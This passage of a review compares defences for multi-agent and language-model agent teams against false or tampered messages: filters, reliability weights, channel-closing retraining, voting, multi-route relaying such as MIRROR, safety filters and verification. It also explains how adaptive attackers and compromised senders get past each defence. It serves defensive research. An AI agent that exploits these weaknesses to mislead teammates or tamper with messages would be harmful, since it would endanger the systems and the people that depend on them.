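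But an honest sender that reports a hazard nobody else can see would also suggest an unusual action. If the agent removes that sender by mistake, all three false messages remain among the other 28, and with k = 8, only 35% of the groups would be clean. The agent would lose both the warning and the guarantee. Sun and colleagues say the detection step itself has no guarantee.

The reward certificates also cover one agent at a time and assume that the others' policies stay fixed. This suits the food and stock tasks, where agents affect each other only through messages. On a road, two certified actions can be dangerous together. Suppose two cars reach a junction, and some benign messages to each car support going first while others support waiting. An attacker who can decide both votes could make both cars go and collide, even though benign messages supported each car's action.

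## What do other defences do, and what do they cost when nobody attacks?

Several other defences barely reduce performance in tests without an attack, but few come with a proof, and those proofs do not cover a compromised sender. Some judge each message before the agent uses it. Others change what the policy relies on, send the same information by several routes, or limit the agent's actions regardless of the messages. By the earlier break-even calculation, even a small reduction in performance can outweigh the protection where attacks are rare.

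### Judging each message

*Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) describes a defence in which each robot estimates the probability that each neighbour is truthful. Nearby robots see overlapping parts of the world, so their reports should agree to a degree that depends on their positions. A statistical model learns how much agreement to expect. The receiver then compares explanations such as "everyone is truthful" and "everyone except the third robot is truthful". It multiplies each message by the resulting probability that its sender is truthful, so a message with a probability near zero has almost no influence.

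The test used six simulated robots exploring a grid. The table shows how much of the free area the team had covered after 58 steps, the time a perfect team would need to cover all of it.

| Team | Without the weights | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 71.9% | 70.4% |
| One self-interested robot that had not trained against the weights | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| One self-interested robot that had trained against them | 52.6% | 56.5% |

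The weights reduced the cooperative team's coverage by 1.5 percentage points, which is small compared with the variation between episodes (a standard deviation of about 7 points). Taking the median of the neighbours' messages instead reduced coverage to 50.9%. A team without messages covered 45.9%, so the median lost about four fifths of the benefit of communication. The robots reported on different areas, and the median discarded most of what only one of them had seen.

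The weights helped much less against a robot that had trained against them. Mitchell and colleagues explain that this weakness is unavoidable, because a filter that accepts nearly all benign messages must also accept a false message that looks enough like a benign one. They therefore suggest judging a filter by the damage an attacker can do with messages that get past it. By that standard the weights were still useful, because the team did better than it would have without messages.

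The designer also has to guess how many senders might be lying. In a separate classification task with eight agents, two of them lying, accuracy was 57.8% when the filter allowed for one liar and 74.8% when it allowed for two. Guessing too high lowered accuracy much less, from 76.8% to 75.1% when there was one liar and the filter allowed for three instead of one.

*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* proposed a filter that tries to repair false messages. One network picks out messages that are probably malicious, and another replaces them with estimates of the originals. In the traffic game with one junction, the filter raised the success rate under attack from 87.2% to 96.4%, compared with 99.9% when nobody attacked. But an attacker retrained against the finished filter cut the predators' return by about 30% in one version of the hunting task and 20% in the other.

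The paper's solution, R-MACRL, trains a series of attackers and filters against each other and uses a mixture of the resulting filters. It raised the team's expected return by between 2% and 11% compared with a single filter. It helps against attackers similar to those in the series, but offers no guarantee against new ones.

In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out a more basic problem with repairing messages. A useful message tells the receiver something it does not already know, so if an attacker replaces the message completely, the receiver may have nothing from which to reconstruct it.

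Their own method, ADMAC, reduces the influence of doubtful messages and does not try to repair them. The agent first gives every possible action a score based on its own observations. Each message then adds to or subtracts from those scores, multiplied by a reliability weight w between 0 and 1:

total score = score from own observations + sum of (w × score from each message)

The higher an action's total score, the more likely the agent is to choose it. For example, suppose a car's own observations give braking a score of 1 and driving on a score of 0, and a false message adds 3 to driving on before weighting. By ADMAC's formula, the car drives on with a probability of 88% if the message's weight, w, is 1 and 33% if w is 0.1. Low weights do not limit the combined harm from many false messages, and five of these messages, each with a weight of 0.1, would bring the probability back up to 62%.

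ADMAC learns the weights from examples in which a message counts as reliable if it favours the action the agent would have taken without tampering. This measures whether a message gives useful advice, which is not quite the same as whether it is true. For example, a true warning counts as unreliable if the agent would not have acted on it even without tampering.

In tests with five agents, ADMAC had the best overall results of four methods, and its way of adding up scores did not reduce performance when nobody attacked. It judged messages least accurately in a treasure hunt where each agent knew only the location of a treasure that another agent had to collect, so the receiver had nothing of its own to compare with a message. ADMAC's recall and precision in sorting messages were 79% and 76% there, compared with 90% and 86% in a food-gathering task. An adaptive attacker would look for messages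 that seem reliable but recommend a harmful action, and these should be easiest to find when the receiver knows least.

### Changing what the policy relies on

Adversarial training exposes a policy to attacks during training so that it can learn to discount false messages. In the ADMAC tests, Yu and colleagues found that this helped under strong attacks but made agents slightly slower at their tasks when nobody attacked. In Tu and colleagues' vehicle tests, it restored detection almost completely against the kind of attack used in training. The main doubt is whether the protection extends to other kinds of attack, since designers cannot train against them all.

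Ma and colleagues' method, DMAC, retrains policies without showing them any false messages. Instead, a second program closes communication channels. This program gets a higher reward when the team does badly and when fewer channels are closed, so it learns to find the channels that the team depends on most. The team then trains again while the program closes those channels, so it has to find other ways to share information.

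Before retraining, the busiest channel in the nine-agent StarCraft task was nearly six times as active as the quietest. Retraining reduced that to less than three times and hardly changed total traffic. The table compares win rates in that task for the T2MAC policy. "Voting over subsets" is Sun and colleagues' Ablated Message Ensemble, and the filter is R-MACRL.

| Defence | No attack | Trained attack | Random messages |
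|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 27.8% | 32.1% |
| Voting over subsets | 82.2% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Detect-and-reconstruct filter | 80.9% | 33.2% | 36.7% |
| Closing channels during retraining | 83.7% | 60.4% | 69.9% |

The filter lowered the win rate when there was no attack because it sometimes mistook a benign message for a malicious one and changed it. This kind of false rejection is riskier than discarding the message, because the receiving agent may act on something the sender never reported rather than only lose information.

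These mistakes lower scores only slightly on average. Ma and colleagues tested two policies in four tasks. With no attack, the filter lowered six of the eight scores and raised the other two. The largest drop was 2.5 percentage points, in a navigation task. In the StarCraft task, scores fell by 0.3 points with the filter and rose by 1.0 with voting, but the results have no margins of error. Chance could easily produce differences of that size even if each figure came from 1,000 games.

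When there was no attack, DMAC raised all eight scores, by 2.1 to 5.7 points. Some of this gain may come from the extra training. DMAC's advantage under attack is much too large for extra training to explain, which suggests that practising without important channels also helps an agent cope when those channels carry false messages.

It is less clear how well DMAC would work against an attacker that adapts to it. Ma and colleagues report the 60.4% win rate against "the same attack" that had reduced the undefended policy to 27.8%. If the attacker was not retrained against the new policy, it may have missed that policy's weaknesses. Spreading traffic also gives more influence to channels that used to be quiet, so an attacker who controls one may be able to do more harm than before.

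Without an attack, the effect of voting over subsets varies much more than this comparison suggests. Voting slightly raised all eight of these scores, but Yu and colleagues found that it performed badly without an attack in the ADMAC tests, because agents could not use information that only one teammate had. Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) report another low score in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*. In Hallway, a coordination task where every message matters, a policy with voting succeeded only 5.3% of the time without an attack, while two other methods succeeded 99.3% and 100% of the time. They attribute the low score to voting, which they consider unsuitable for small tasks of this kind. They show the same policy without voting only in a chart, so the exact effect of voting is hard to state. Still, all three results fit the earlier argument that, without an attack, voting preserves performance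 only when teammates' messages overlap.

Song and colleagues protect messages by changing how agents write them. They give every object, property and value its own long list of random numbers, and combine these lists into a message. Two long random lists rarely resemble each other, so a moderate change to a message seldom makes one value look like another. The method is meant to withstand noise and small deliberate changes in transit.

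With the new format, the success rate in Hallway fell only from 100% to 92.7% under the strongest one-step attack. On a StarCraft map, the win rate fell from 67.2% to 18.6% under the same kind of attack, only slightly better than the 15.1% of a policy with voting. The new format did not appear to reduce performance without an attack, but it cannot stop a compromised sender from writing a false position in the correct format.

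### Sending the same information by several routes

If an attacker controls only some of the routes between sender and receiver, the receiver can compare the copies that arrive by different routes. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) uses this comparison to protect the numbers that agents exchange while they are learning. It does not cover the messages that trained agents use to choose actions.

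Each agent sends its latest estimates to its neighbours, which forward them to their own neighbours. A receiver uses an estimate only if enough identical copies arrive. Suppose an attacker can corrupt at most F transmissions across the network at each step. Two agents can then exchange estimates safely if at least r paths of one or two links connect them, where r is more than 2F. The receiver requires r − F identical copies. The attacker can corrupt at most F true copies, so at least r − F remain, and it can create at most F copies of a false estimate, which is fewer than r − F.

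With F = 1 and r = 3, a receiver needs two matching copies. One corrupted transmission can remove one of the three true copies, but it cannot produce two false ones. The proof also requires that any two agents with fewer than r such paths between them have at most r − 2F − 1, which is zero in this example. Otherwise one agent might accept a second agent's estimates while the second does not accept the first's.

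Lee and Panagou prove that under these conditions the agents' estimates settle on the same values as they would without an attack. Earlier methods guaranteed only that the estimates would end up near those values. The proof covers estimates that are weighted sums of known features, not neural networks. In a simulation, a team of ten agents that used neural networks earned about as much reward with one or two corrupted transmissions per step as without an attack.

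The relaying takes a lot of bandwidth. In the recommended network for ten agents and F = 1, three agents connect to everyone and the other seven connect only to those three, which makes 48 direct transmissions at each step. If every agent forwards everything it receives to all its neighbours, as the method specifies, the team also sends 306 relayed copies at each step.

The limit on attacks, F, is also strict because it covers the whole network. Interference around one of the three central agents could corrupt nine transmissions at once. Every agent also has to be honest, because a compromised sender could give all its neighbours the same false estimate and every copy would match.

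*MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to teams of language-model agents. Software agents often exchange messages through outside services that decrypt them and can therefore change them. He and colleagues' attack on messages between agents could happen inside such a service. *MIRROR* sends each message by several routes, such as different service providers. With five routes, three carry the full message and two carry only a short fingerprint computed from it. The receiver accepts the message if at least three routes give the same fingerprint.

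In tests with five routes, attacks always failed when the attacker controlled one or two routes and always succeeded when it controlled three or more. As Lun and colleagues say, this follows directly from the design, so the tests mainly show that the software works. The important question is whether the routes are independent, because five routes through one company can all fail together. Splitting them two, two and one among three companies protects against any one company. All the routes in the experiments shared one underlying system, so the results do not show how independent real routes would be.

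MIRROR uses no extra language-model tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Another defence, in which a separate language model judged the messages, used 35 times as many tokens as running without a defence. The judge rejected no benign outputs in one software framework, but in another it rejected 10% to 44% of them, depending on the task. MIRROR does not interpret messages, so it cannot reject one because of its content.

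This defence needs about three times the bandwidth, and Lun and colleagues did not measure the delay or how often benign messages fail to get through. Extra routes can make delivery more reliable. If a message needs three of five routes to work, and each route independently fails 5% of the time, the message is lost about 0.1% of the time. But if an attacker blocks two routes, the other three must all work, and the message is lost about 14% of the time.

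This defence also requires an honest sender, because a compromised one can send the same false message by every route. Digital signatures would detect a change in transit with only one route, and Lun and colleagues recommend them where a system for managing keys already exists. MIRROR is mainly useful where no such system exists.

### Limiting actions whatever the messages say

A runtime safety filter checks an action just before the agent takes it, and replaces it if it would break a safety rule. If the filter uses only the agent's own sensors, false messages cannot change the result of the check.

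For example, suppose a car can see 40 metres of clear road, takes half a second to react and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. At a speed of v metres a second, it needs 0.5v + v²/12 metres to stop. The filter would limit it to about 19 metres a second, even if eight messages reported that the next 100 metres were clear. If those reports were true, the car could safely drive at almost 32 metres a second, so the filter would make it about 40% slower than necessary.

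This loss of performance is greatest where messages are most useful. A filter that also allows for a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van 10 metres ahead would limit the car to about 8 metres a second, and a true report that nobody is there could not raise the limit. Similarly, a filter that required the cars in Böhm and colleagues' study to be safe without messages would keep them at the 1.2-second gap.

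An adaptive attacker can still choose the worst action that the filter permits. For instance, it can use false warnings to make a car stop repeatedly, unless the filter also restricts unnecessary stops. The filter needs working sensors and at least one safe action, and an aircraft that receives a collision alert may have no safe action.

Formal verification checks a policy before anyone uses it by calculating what could happen in a mathematical model of the system. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applied this to teams of three, five and seven simulated drones. The drones moved on a 20-by-20 grid to capture three targets, and each message was one of 128 codes.

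The drones' neural networks were too complicated to verify directly, so Farooq and Iqbal trained decision trees, which are long sequences of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the networks. In the five-drone team, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. A program then calculated the probability of events such as collisions in a model of drones that followed the trees.

The five-drone team met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements. The calculated chance of a collision in an episode was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The team missed two performance requirements. It captured every target in time in 43.8% of episodes, below the required 50%, and its drones did not specialise in different roles often enough. Teams of three and seven drones also met all the safety requirements.

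These guarantees do not cover corrupted messages. None of the 18 requirements is about them, and the model of how neighbouring drones behave comes from recordings of normal operation. The 97.9% agreement was also measured in normal operation. A false message could put a drone in a situation that the recordings do not contain, where the tree may not behave like the network.

Even with benign messages, the guarantee covers only the trees. A tree that disagrees with its network 2.1% of the time could disagree about four times in a 200-step episode, and in the worst case each disagreement could cause a collision. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this makes the worst-case bound useless, and rely instead on simulations of the original networks. In 10,000 episodes the collision rate was 0.2%, close to the calculated figure. This is good evidence for the conditions they simulated, but not a proof.

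Verification does not slow the drones down, but the calculations took 52 minutes for five drones and nearly four hours for seven. Restricting the drones to 128 codes made verification easier without an obvious loss of performance. They completed the task 73.8% of the time, compared with 70.2% and 71.8% for two methods that used unrestricted lists of numbers. To cover corrupted messages, the model would have to let a drone receive any code at any time, and the drones might then fail some of the safety requirements they now meet.

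### Assumptions, protection and cost

| Defence | Main assumption | Protection | Cost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness weights | Nearby agents see overlapping things | Good against senders that have not adapted to the weights | 1.5 points of coverage, within normal variation |
| Detect-and-reconstruct filter | Attacks resemble those in training | Partial, and weaker against an attacker that adapts | From a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 1 |
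| ADMAC's reliability weights | The receiver's own observations can expose bad advice | Partial, and weaker when only the sender has the information | None from the way it adds up scores |
| Adversarial training | Attacks resemble those in training | Good against similar attacks | Slightly slower completion of tasks |
| Closing channels during retraining | Other channels can carry the information | Large gains in tests, but no guarantee | None; win rates rose by 2 to 6 points |
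| Noise-resistant message format | The sender is honest | Strong in simple tasks, weak in complex ones | No loss apparent |
| Two-hop relaying | Every agent is honest and few transmissions are corrupted | Proof for learning updates in the simplest kind of model | Many extra transmissions |
| MIRROR | The sender is honest and most routes are sound | Proof against changes in transit | About three times the bandwidth, plus an unmeasured delay |
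| Safety filter using own sensors | The sensors work and a safe action exists | Blocks actions that the sensors show to be unsafe | Benefits that the sensors cannot confirm |
| Verification of the drone policies | Messages are benign and the trees match the networks | None against corrupted messages | Up to four hours of computing before use |
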